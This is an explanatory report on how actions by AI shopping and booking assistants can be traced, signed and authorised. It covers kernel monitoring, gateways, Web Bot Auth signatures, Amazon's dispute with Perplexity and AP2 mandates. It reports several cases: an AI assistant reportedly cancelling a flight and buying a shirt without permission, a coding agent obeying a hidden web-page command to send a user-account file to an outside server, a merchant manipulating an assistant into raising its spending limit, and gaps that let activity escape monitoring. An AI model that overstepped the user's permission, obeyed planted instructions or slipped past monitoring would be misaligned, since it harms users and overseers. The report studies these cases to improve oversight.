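Recording inside the software gives the most detailed account, including the tool's name, the values sent, the reply and the step that led to the call. But it captures only what its programmers set it up to record. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that a single shell command (an instruction that can start any other program on the computer) takes the assistant's activity out of view.

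Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, faced the same problem when they built a tracer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has hooks, points at which it reports an event to outside software, but these may not cover every route to a tool. LEDGER therefore also copies the whole session transcript and treats the copy as authoritative. It adds coverage records, which flag missing or unfamiliar entries that a simpler tracer would silently drop. A contact record for consumers could flag gaps in the same way. An investigator who read "one browser task, pages not recorded" would at least know where to look.

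A gateway is a program or machine between the assistant's computer and the internet. If the network has no other way out, the gateway's log will include every destination, even one that a helper program contacted without the assistant's software recording it. Meta's Sentinel is such a gateway for Muse. The log doesn't include the reason for each contact. Most web traffic is encrypted, so without further measures the gateway can usually record the destination's name, the time and the amount of data, but not the page visited or the order placed.

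The provider can set the gateway to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but then passwords and card numbers pass through the gateway in readable form. The gateway also misses traffic that takes another route. For example, when ChatGPT works inside the Chrome browser on a user's laptop, the traffic leaves through the user's home connection.

AgentSight monitors the assistant from the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, when chosen events occur. One program reads the messages between the assistant and its model where the encryption library handles them in readable form. Another records when a program starts, opens a file or connects to the network. AgentSight then links the two streams by tracking which program started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and searching those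 events for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply.

AgentSight, a monitoring tool, records the activity of helper programs and doesn't depend on the assistant's software to report anything. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent obeyed the command and sent a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the sequence from the first page to the outgoing data, and condensed 521 events into 37. A log of tool calls might have shown only that a script ran successfully.

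Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed three coding tasks, running each three times with it and three times without. The slowdown was 0.4% when compiling a program, 3.4% when reading through a code collection and 4.9% when writing code, an average of 2.9%. The largest slowdown added about one second to a 22.5-second task. Because there were few runs and a model's response time varies anyway, these results are better evidence that the slowdown is small than of its exact size. None of the tasks involved a browser or a purchase.

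There is less evidence that the recording covers every contact. Zheng and colleagues argue that no action on the system can escape observation at the kernel, but they report case studies rather than a rate of missed contacts. Shopping likely involves exceptions. For example, Chrome has its encryption code built in, so a probe on the computer's shared encryption library would not capture its pages in readable form, although the kernel would still record the connections. The joining rules can also go wrong when two tasks running at once both contact a service within the same half-second.

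Zheng and colleagues call the kernel and the network "tamper-proof boundaries". The assistant may be unable to tamper with them, but the provider controls the kernel, the gateway and the trace, so they give a user less protection in a dispute with the provider than the phrase suggests.

### What changes with the route

When the assistant connects to a service directly, spans are usually enough to record the contact. When it uses a browser, the provider also needs a network capture, a list of every request the browser made. Opening restaurant site C may cause the browser to contact a dozen advertising and analytics companies that the assistant did not choose. The contact record should include these companies, because they received at least the browser's internet address, and note that C's page caused the contact.

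The network capture doesn't show what the model received as input, so the provider has to save the page or a screenshot before and after each important click. A saved page includes text further down, such as cancellation terms, while a screenshot shows whether a pop-up covered those terms at the time. Ideally the provider keeps whichever one the model received. For the user whose flight Instinct reportedly cancelled, this record would show whether the page displayed the terms before the button that cancelled the ticket.

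Trace headers rarely help with ordinary websites. W3C notes that a web page's request to another company's server may fail if it includes a tracing header the server hasn't agreed to accept. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) included a plan to send trace information back in replies, where a browser could read it. If websites adopted this, the assistant's browser could save the site's identifier for the visit along with the page.

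When the assistant makes a phone call, the gateway may record a connection to a telephone company, but not which restaurant the assistant called. The provider therefore needs the number dialled, the start and end times, and a recording or transcript. A recording is better, because speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty" and leave no sign of the mistake in the transcript. But some places, including California, generally require everyone on a private call to consent to the recording. If the provider keeps only a transcript, it should at least note which program produced it.

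Monitoring the assistant cannot reveal the suppliers behind an aggregator, such as a travel site that gets its rooms from a wholesaler. The aggregator has to name the supplier in its reply, preferably with the supplier's own booking number, and the assistant's provider can make this a condition of the connection. Until the aggregator does this, the accurate entry is "supplier not reported", because a blank could mean that there was no supplier.

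### Where each value came from

Even a complete list of contacts may not explain why a courier went to the wrong house. For that, an investigator needs argument provenance, a record of where each value in a tool call came from. For the dinner order it might look like this:

| Value sent to service A | Source |
|---|---|
| Four people | The user's message |
| Delivery address | The user's saved profile |
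| Price limit of $80, food only | The user's message, plus the model's guess that fees don't count |
| Restaurant r-318 | First item in A's reply to the search |
| "No peanuts" | The user's message |

The third row puts on record how the assistant read "under $80", which the default logs could not show.

In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues describe an assistant's run as a graph. Its points include the user's requests, tool replies, items in memory and the values the model writes into tool calls. Each link between points has a type, such as derivation. If the user moved house in May and the profile still has the old address, the graph can correctly record that the address in an order derives from the profile even though the address is wrong.

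Producing the links is the hard part. Software can search earlier messages for the same text, which works well for an address but badly for the number 4, which may appear in a dozen places. Wang and colleagues use "candidate links" for uncertain cases, to mark only a possible contribution. A stronger method is to have ordinary software do the copying instead of the model. The model writes "the address in the profile", and the software inserts the address and records where it got it.

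Argument provenance also helps detect manipulation. If text from C's page turns up in a message to a company the user never mentioned, C's page may have contained hidden instructions. But it is uncertain how well assistants can keep such records. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain from sources to outcome.

### A test for completeness

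A provider that records both a trace and a gateway log can check one against the other. For each task, it compares every destination in the gateway log with the contacts declared in the trace, matching them by name and time. Any destination without a match counts as a gap until somebody explains it.

Suppose the gateway's log for the dinner order has nine destinations.

| Destination in the gateway's log | Declared in the trace? | Result |
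|---|---|---|
| Service A | Yes | Match |
| Service B, three attempts | Yes, but only one attempt | Two attempts missing |
| Restaurant site C | Yes | Match |
| A map service | No | Gap |
| Five advertising and analytics companies | No | Five gaps |

The trace lists only three of the nine destinations. The browser's network capture shows that C's page triggered the connections to the five advertising and analytics companies. The ninth destination was the map service, to which a helper program had sent the user's home address to work out the distance to each restaurant. That was probably harmless, but the user had no way of knowing about it.

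The comparison should also run in the other direction. A contact may appear in the trace but not in the gateway's log because the request failed before it left the computer, the software reused a saved copy of an earlier reply, or the request went out by another path. The last possibility is the most serious because it would mean the gateway's log is incomplete.

The test must match traffic to tasks. Muse and Instinct run on cloud computers, which makes this easier if each user has a separate machine, although one user can have two tasks running at once. Background traffic such as software updates will also appear. The provider must publish a list of the traffic it excludes, because it could use an unpublished list to hide a contact. A stricter gateway could block any request without a trace identifier. Undeclared contacts would then fail immediately, but so would some bookings that would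 otherwise have worked.

The test will not detect a contact that avoids both the trace and the gateway, or anything that happens after a request reaches another company.

### Where the trace stops

In principle, a trace can continue through any number of companies. The Model Context Protocol announcement describes one that starts in the assistant, follows a tool call to a service and then to whatever that service calls next, and appears as a single tree. This works only if every company sends its trace records to the same place, and a delivery company has little reason to send its internal records to an assistant provider. In practice, the provider's tree stops at the call to the first service. At best, that service holds the rest under the same identifier.

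Often A won't have that identifier either. W3C's standard requires a participating company to pass the header on, but a restaurant chain doesn't have to participate. A server that doesn't support tracing will ignore the header, and the next company down the line won't receive it. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, documentation from a company that sells monitoring software, notes that the two sides of an MCP connection produce separate traces by default, and suggests that this can be useful when different teams run each side.

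A company may also break the trace on purpose. W3C allows a service to replace the incoming identifier with a new one for privacy or security. The identifier lets the service link several requests from one task and draw conclusions about the person behind them. An attacker who sends thousands of requests with the recording flag set could run up a large storage bill, or reuse identifiers until the records are useless. W3C asks companies to restart traces as little as possible, but a cautious delivery service might well restart every trace that arrives from an outside assistant.

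A can keep the connection after a restart by storing the incoming identifier as an ordinary field next to its new one, which adds 32 characters to an order. If B had done the same with the search that timed out, its records would show whether the request ever arrived.

Finding the identifier in A's records would still not prove that this provider's assistant sent the order. The identifier is only a number in a header, and any program that has seen it can copy it.

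## How a service can tell that an assistant is calling, and whose it is

Any program can copy a trace identifier, so delivery service A needs some other proof of who sent the dinner order. Most services have no such proof, because an assistant that uses the customer's login sends the same password or cookie as the customer, and often the same card number. These credentials show only that the sender has access to the account, which was a fair substitute for identifying the customer when few other people or programs were likely to have that access.

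Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, shows why it can be hard for a service to tell an assistant from a customer. According to a US appeals court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's shop. The clicks come from the user's own computer, so Amazon's ordinary log would show a customer shopping. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that banks and airlines have the same difficulty.

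Services have three older ways to identify an assistant, each with a weakness. A browser names itself in a line called the user-agent string, but a sender can write anything there, and an assistant may need to name an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. An internet address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers, so it may not show who sent the request. A provider and a service can share a secret code, but no provider can arrange that with every website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes these weaknesses and proposes that the provider sign every request its assistant sends.

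### A signed request, step by step

One proposal is a draft from Web Bot Auth, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a finished IETF standard for signing web requests.

The provider first creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but not to make one.

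Before sending the dinner order to A, the provider's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. The draft requires A's web name, or the full address of the request, and the address that leads to the provider's keys. A careful provider would sign more, and the order might then look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: service-a.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:pX9k...:
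traceparent: 00-4f0c8a2e91b7d3564ae01f7b2c9d8e63-5be20d97a4c6183f-01
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "content-digest" "traceparent"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796406123;expires=1796406183;
                 keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2Vb...:
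```

A uses `Signature-Agent` to find the provider's public keys, and `keyid` identifies which key to use. The brackets in `Signature-Input` list the signed parts. The `created` and `expires` times, in seconds since the start of 1970, make this signature valid for one minute. The last line is the signature.

A's server fetches the public key, unless it already has a recent copy. It uses the request to rebuild the text that the provider should have signed, then checks the signature against that text. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part on the way. An earlier version of the draft, which Meunier and Major published in June 2026, recommends distinguishing three outcomes: verified, invalid and unverified. "Unverified" covers cases such as an outage at the website that publishes the keys. A should log the outcome, because otherwise an ordinary outage could later look like a forgery.

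The draft doesn't require the provider to sign the contents of the message. If the provider signs only A's web name, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature on a different order to A until it expires, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. The `Content-Digest` line prevents this by holding a fingerprint calculated from the contents, so removing "no peanuts" from the order would change the fingerprint and break the signature.

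The provider can also sign extra headers. Signing `traceparent`, as in the example, solves the problem of copied trace identifiers, because another program that copied one couldn't sign it with the provider's key.

### What the service can store

After a successful check, A can store the address of the keys with the order and search its logs for that address, as it now does for internet addresses. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the assistant, whether the assistant is honest or whether anyone authorised the request.

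Even so, the signature is better evidence than an ordinary log entry, because A could have edited its log but couldn't have produced the signature. The draft forbids signatures based on a shared secret because A could use that secret to forge a request.

To use the signature in a dispute, A has to keep the signature, the signed parts and the public key. Providers are supposed to replace their keys regularly and remove the old ones from their websites, so the key may no longer be there by the time a traveller complains about a booking. Meunier and Major recommend that the provider's website also sign its list of keys, with dates. If A keeps that signed list, it can show much later that the key was the provider's at the time of the order.

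Checking every request takes computing time, so a service may check one signature and then issue a session cookie for the requests that follow. If the checkout request carries only the cookie, the record of the purchase is hardly better than it would be without signatures. A service could avoid this by asking for a new signature before each order or cancellation. Someone who steals a private key can also sign requests, and the draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. A provider could therefore argue that someone else sent the order, though it would need evidence of a theft to be convincing.

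If a request is unsigned, the service can't tell whether it came from a person or from an assistant whose provider doesn't sign requests.

The draft is still open to change. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) dates its first version as a working group document to 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The work is behind schedule, since the group was meant to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to Nati Elimelech's blog explainer *web-bot-auth*. The blog also reports that OpenAI signed requests from Operator, an earlier browser assistant, that Google was experimenting with signatures, and that the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel could already check them.

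### What Visa and Mastercard add

A restaurant can't tell from a web address and a key whether to trust the company behind them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds vetting. Visa must approve an assistant for its shopping programme before the assistant gets its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The assistant signs its requests using the same IETF standard as Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* provides the specification and sample code for merchants and developers.

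The protocol also has fields for information that a signature alone lacks. Visa describes one for the assistant's intent (to get details of a specific product or to buy it) and another for recognising the consumer. Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* gives a loyalty number and a device identifier as examples of what the second field could contain. Another part of the protocol covers payment.

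The intent field could have helped with Luitel's shirt. If the assistant had stated that it was requesting product details and then placed an order, the merchant could have noticed the mismatch. But the assistant fills in the field itself, and a model that misread "do not buy" would probably fill it in wrongly too.

According to Legal Context Protocol, a project that documents how legal terms could fit into such systems, the same private key signs both the web request and the consumer and payment information. If so, the merchant has the assistant's claim about who the customer is, but nothing signed by the customer. Proving that the user gave permission requires a separate record.

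Mastercard announced its own scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It uses "agentic tokens", which are substitute card numbers for purchases by registered assistants, so the payment record can show which purchases an assistant made and which the user made by hand. But a token appears only when somebody pays, so it can't identify an assistant that only searched for restaurant tables or cancelled a flight. Digital Transactions reports that Cloudflare is working with Mastercard and American Express on authenticating assistants with Web Bot Auth, which would also cover visits before a payment.

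### Provider, instance, user and task

A useful record of whose assistant is calling may need to identify the provider, the instance, the user and the task. The instance is the particular copy of the assistant that acted, such as the Muse running on one user's cloud computer.

| What the service receives | Provider | Instance | User | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password or cookie | No | No | The account, but not who is using it | No |
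| User-agent string | Claimed, not proved | No | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Control of a web address and its key | Only if each instance has its own key | No | Only if the provider signs a task identifier |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | An assistant that Visa has approved | Probably not | The assistant's statement | Only an intent to look or buy |
| Mastercard agentic token | A registered assistant, at payment | Not directly | The card account | No |

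A provider could give every instance its own key, but an instance usually serves one person, so every website could use the key to recognise that person. The June draft banned keys tied to an individual. The September version drops the explicit ban but still warns that such keys reveal personal information and allow tracking, and it suggests keys that represent a company or a role.

Signing a new identifier for each task is probably the best compromise. The service would learn nothing lasting about the user from the identifier. If there was a complaint, the service could quote the identifier to the assistant's provider, whose records connect it to the instance and the user. The provider would need to have kept those records and be willing to cooperate.

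An assistant may send a request through a remote browser that another company runs. The June draft includes an example in which both the assistant and the browser company sign the request. The service can then record both, although the signatures don't prove that the assistant had authorised the browser company to act for it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

All these schemes are voluntary, and a provider may have a reason not to identify its assistant. Amazon and Perplexity have been in a dispute over this since 2025.

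Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to use only the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An assistant that followed both rules could look at products but couldn't buy one through a customer's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not be allowed in the shop. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

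Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. It reasoned that Perplexity's users access Amazon's computers, but Perplexity itself probably doesn't. Under the statute, the assistant is "a tool, not a person", a phrase quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog.

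On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reinstate the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

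No court in the case has yet made a final decision on whether an assistant must identify itself. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the Ninth Circuit ruled only on a preliminary injunction and didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation. The ruling makes hacking law a weak way to force an assistant to identify itself, at least if it works through the user's own computer. Amazon can still argue that customers and providers must follow its terms. ZwillGen also suggests that an assistant's technical design may affect the result. Muse runs on a computer that Meta provides, so a court may treat it differently from Comet.

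Perplexity told the court that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). If every visit by the assistant counts as the user's own, the user may find it harder to disown an order. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the word "access" in a hacking law. It didn't rule that every visit by an assistant counts as the user's own, or settle who pays for an unwanted order.

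### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. According to Constantin, users saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see the passwords it uses, but that doesn't address the complaint about storing them.

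United Airlines followed on 11 November. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the company argues that sharing login details with an assistant can expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's air miles. It adds that automated actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a human has to confirm that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. The restriction also covers bookings through travel agencies and aggregators.

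United's new contract terms are broad. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software that searches for flights or takes "semi-autonomous action", even if the passenger supervises or approves what it does. A customer who checks every step and presses the last button could therefore be in breach. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United may cancel reservations that violate the terms.

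The check-in rule is a strong reason to keep assistants out of check-in, but it doesn't explain a ban on searching for flights. The warning about unintended purchases is more persuasive, given the flight that Instinct reportedly cancelled without permission. United may also have a commercial motive. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers.

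Smalley reports that in early November Bank of America warned customers never to share user IDs and passwords with AI agents. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) quotes Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, who finds that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. This is one restaurateur's impression, and it depends on being able to recognise an AI booking.

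The August ban that Jackson reports at Resy was narrower. It applied to one user, and Resy still works with assistants it has approved. EMARKETER's *Amex brings Resy to Anthropic’s Claude for easy discoverability* describes the arrangement that Resy's owner, American Express, made for one of them, Claude.

Providers reply that when a service blocks an assistant, it blocks its own customer. According to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop Amazon's users from using Comet, and said that AI agents don't see Amazon's advertising. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, agrees that users operate the tool. The Ninth Circuit also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

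Amazon says that apps which buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps and online travel agencies do. Asking for openness is reasonable, because a restaurant can't correct a wrong booking with a company it doesn't know is involved. But Amazon isn't neutral about which apps to allow, because it sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant. The same principle should also apply to Amazon's Buy For Me, which orders from outside merchants for Amazon's customers.

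### What blocking does to the records

When a service blocks an assistant and the user books by hand instead, the service's record is simpler because the account holder actually made the booking, but the wider effects of blocking are less helpful.

Assistants that identify themselves are the easiest for a service to block. Meunier and Major designed their signing scheme for honest senders who want websites to recognise them. If a service blocks every assistant it recognises, providers have less reason to sign requests, and the service will have fewer signatures in its logs.

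Customers also have a reason to keep quiet about using an assistant. If an assistant books a United flight for the wrong day, the customer's best explanation is that the assistant made a mistake, but saying so means admitting a breach of contract, and they could lose the ticket. United promises to tell customers where to get help if an agent takes an unintended action. This will reveal mistakes only if customers can ask for help without risking the booking.

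The way a service refuses also affects what the assistant provider can record. Amazon's pop-up gives a reason, so Meta could log "refused by Amazon" and tell the user that Muse hadn't compared Amazon's prices. In the dinner order, service B didn't answer. B may have been slow or silently dropping requests from assistants, and the provider's log would look the same in both cases. A clear refusal would at least explain why B's restaurants were missing from the options. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, a service can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, which gives the assistant a chance to identify itself.

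Raj Ananthanpillai told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable", and argued for verified identity tokens. His company, Trua, sells identity verification, so he has an obvious interest in that answer. But for record-keeping, an approved connection with signed requests is better than a general ban or unidentified traffic, because the service knows which provider to ask about a mistake. An approved connection also lets the service decide which assistants its customers may use, and Perplexity is in court partly because Amazon wants to make that decision.

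## Proving what the user authorised

Service A can check the signature on the dinner order to learn which company's assistant sent it, but the signature doesn't show whether the user wanted a meal from A or was willing to pay $91 for it. If the assistant uses a direct connection, A's only proof of permission is usually an access token, which the user may have approved weeks ago.

### A standing access token

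A issues the token through OAuth, the protocol involved in the case of Luitel's unwanted shirt. The assistant's software sends the user to A's login page. After the user signs in, A displays the permissions the assistant has requested, such as "view your orders" and "place orders". If the user agrees, A sends the software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for the token. The software then attaches the token to each request it sends to A. Access tokens often expire within hours, but A may also issue a refresh token, which lets the software get new access tokens without asking the user again.

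If a user claims never to have connected the assistant, A can use the token to show when the account holder agreed and to which permissions. But, as with the shirt, the token contains nothing from today's request, such as the $80 limit.

Narrower tokens would help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "Handle my travel" doesn't specify a spending limit or whether the assistant may buy a non-refundable ticket, and that the assistant's software still has to revoke access when a task ends. A token that A issued for one order and then cancelled would be much better evidence of what the user authorised, but the user would have to visit A's login page for every order.

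### How AP2 divides the work

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, replaces the general permission with a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user allowed the assistant to buy and on what terms. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) compares mandates to a kind of signed token that is common in OAuth. The main difference is that a mandate describes a particular purchase, or at least sets limits on one.

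The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026 and has five roles.

| Role | In the dinner order | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The assistant | Fills the basket, drafts the mandates and presents them |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen | Shows the user the terms and obtains consent |
| Credential provider | The user's wallet | Checks the Payment Mandate, then releases a payment credential |
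| Merchant | Service A | Checks the Checkout Mandate, then completes the order |
| Merchant payment processor | A's payment company | Checks that the credential is for this purchase |

One company can play several roles. The approval screen may be part of the assistant's own app, but it must run on ordinary code without a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from manipulating a model, so the protocol treats every AI agent as a possible attacker and keeps the checks outside the model.

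The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy. The Payment Mandate shows the payment companies how much they may pay, to whom and from which card. To link the two, A signs the basket with its final prices, and both mandates include a fingerprint of that signed basket. If someone tries to use the payment approval for a different basket, the fingerprints won't match.

### With the user present

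If the user is still in the chat at checkout, the dinner order goes like this:

1. The assistant fills the basket. A signs it, with $76 for food, $15 in fees and a total of $91.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates and passes them to the approval screen.
3. The screen shows the terms. The user approves them, perhaps with a face scan, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment credential.
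5. The assistant sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to A. A confirms that the basket is the one it signed, and its payment company takes the money.
6. A and its payment company return signed receipts.

If the user complains about the price, A can now produce a signed approval of $91.

The records may also help with the late delivery, depending on what A put in the signed basket, because AP2 leaves the basket's contents to the shopping protocol. The sample basket in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, for a pair of sneakers, includes the shipping method and a 30-day return policy. A could also include its quoted delivery time and the peanut note, and would then find it hard to deny either.

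The specification states that an ordinary web checkout can often do the same job when the user is present. Mandates matter more when the user has left the assistant to buy something on its own.

### With the user away

Before leaving, the user approves open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. They also contain the assistant's public key, so another program can't use copies of them. When the assistant finds a suitable basket, it writes closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. The wallet and A receive both sets of mandates, and each checks that the purchase is within the limits.

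AP2 has built-in limits on the amount, the payee, the payment method and the payment date, and it can allow repeat purchases up to a total budget. The user can also restrict the merchants and list acceptable items with quantities. The quantities have to match exactly, so a merchant can't add to the order. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a company that doesn't recognise a limit to treat it as failed. The company can then ask for the user's direct approval.

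AP2 also forbids the assistant to use an open mandate for a second attempt until it has a receipt rejecting the first. This should prevent a double dinner order when A is slow to reply. However, AP2 puts the duty mainly on the assistant's own software. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

### "Under $80" as a number

Suppose the user of the dinner example leaves the assistant to buy without further approval. The assistant takes "under $80" to mean the whole charge, and drafts this open Payment Mandate (with long values shortened):

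```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 7999 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "a", "name": "Service A" },
                   { "id": "b", "name": "Service B" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "Qm7t..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the assistant's public key)" },
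  "iat": 1796406030,
  "exp": 1796407200
}
```

The limit is in cents, and 7999 is the largest amount under $80. The `reference` entry links this mandate to the open Checkout Mandate. The last two lines make this mandate valid from 17:40:30 until 18:00, because a meal ordered later would be unlikely to arrive by 19:00.

When the assistant tries to pay A, its closed mandate contains this line:

```
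"payment_amount": { "amount": 9100, "currency": "USD" }
```

AP2's *Payment Mandate* applies the amount range to this final figure, so fees count. Since 9100 is more than 7999, the wallet must refuse the payment. The user isn't charged the $91 but gets no dinner unless the assistant finds a cheaper one or gets the user to approve the higher price.

If the user meant the spending limit to cover only the food, AP2 has no built-in limit that fits. Its payment limits apply to the total, and its basket limits cover merchants and items but not prices, so the assistant would need a workaround.

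| What the assistant puts in the mandate | Result for $76 of food plus $15 in fees |
|---|---|
| Total of at most $79.99 | Fails |
| Total of at most $95, to leave room for fees | Passes |
| A new limit on the food subtotal, at most $79.99, with room for fees in the total | Passes if A supports the new limit, otherwise fails |

The $95 limit would also allow $94 of food with a $1 fee, which nobody intended. A limit on the food subtotal would be more accurate, and AP2 lets developers define new limits. But any merchant that hasn't adopted the subtotal limit would have to refuse the order. Until many merchants support it, assistants will probably leave extra room in the limit on the total.

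That extra room is also a security problem. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant claims in its product information that the purchase may need a higher limit, and the assistant drafts a mandate for up to $80. The user approves it, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera in a transaction where every signature is valid.

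The specification requires amounts in whole cents, but one of its own examples gives the maximum as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A developer who copied that style would write a $79.99 maximum as 79.99, and a wallet that followed the rule would interpret it as less than a dollar.

The user's other conditions are harder to express. AP2's payment date limits when the payment is made, not when the food arrives. The assistant could list only dishes that it believes contain no peanuts, but a valid mandate would then depend on how the assistant read the menu.

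### The mandates in a dispute

Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the closed mandate it was issued for. The Checkout Receipt records whether A accepted the order and gives A's order number. The Payment Receipt gives a payment number and may include confirmation numbers from the payment processor and the card network. To check these records, an investigator verifies the signatures and any limits, recalculates the fingerprint of the signed basket, and confirms that the mandates and receipts match. According to AP2, a card network could then compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint.

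AP2 treats records that pass these checks as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That slightly overstates what they prove, because they only show what somebody signed. Aviv and colleagues note that the approval screen could show a summary that differs from the signed fields. The receipts also stop when the companies accept the order and payment, so they wouldn't show that the food came at 19:25.

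The value of a user's mandate as evidence depends heavily on whose key signed it. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user gets a digital credential from an outside issuer that the merchant and payment companies trust, such as a bank, and the user's approval creates a signature with it. In the other, the assistant provider signs with its own key after its approval screen has obtained consent. The mandate is then the provider's statement that the user agreed. This is better evidence than an editable log, because the provider can't secretly change it after sending it to A. But it can't settle a dispute in which the user says the screen never appeared, because the provider's statement is what the user disputes.

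Someone also has to produce the records, and AP2 leaves their retention and retrieval out of its scope. It lists the assistant and the merchant as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate, and the payment companies as possible sources of the Payment Mandate, but doesn't list the user for either. A card network could confirm that the user authorised $91, but it would have to ask A or the assistant provider what the money was for. Even then, some sellers may be hard to identify. Aviv and colleagues warn that when a marketplace is the merchant in the mandate, the business that set the terms and supplied the goods can stay hidden. For the dinner, the signed payee would be A, and the restaurant might appear only in A's basket, if at all.

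### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, says AP2 defines how the user's intent is "created and shared" and Verifiable Intent defines how it is "proven". The two overlap more than this suggests, since both use mandates in the same signed format. Verifiable Intent's most useful addition is a fixed chain from the card to the user's device to the assistant.

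Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) sets out up to three layers of signed credentials:

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wallet or other credential provider | The user's email address, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The final purchase, or limits plus the assistant's public key | 15 minutes for a final purchase, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
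| 3 | The assistant | The final payment details for the card network and the final basket for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer identifies the key that must sign the next, so a verifier can trace the assistant's purchase back to the cardholder's device. The third layer exists only when the user is away, but the user's device signs the second layer in both modes. This avoids the weakness of a mandate that the assistant provider signs for the user, although someone else with access to the device could still approve a purchase.

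AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the assistant finish the task, and the dinner mandate lasts about 20 minutes. But a permission that lasts 30 days has some of the same weakness as an old OAuth token. It still has limits, but the user may have forgotten about it or changed their mind.

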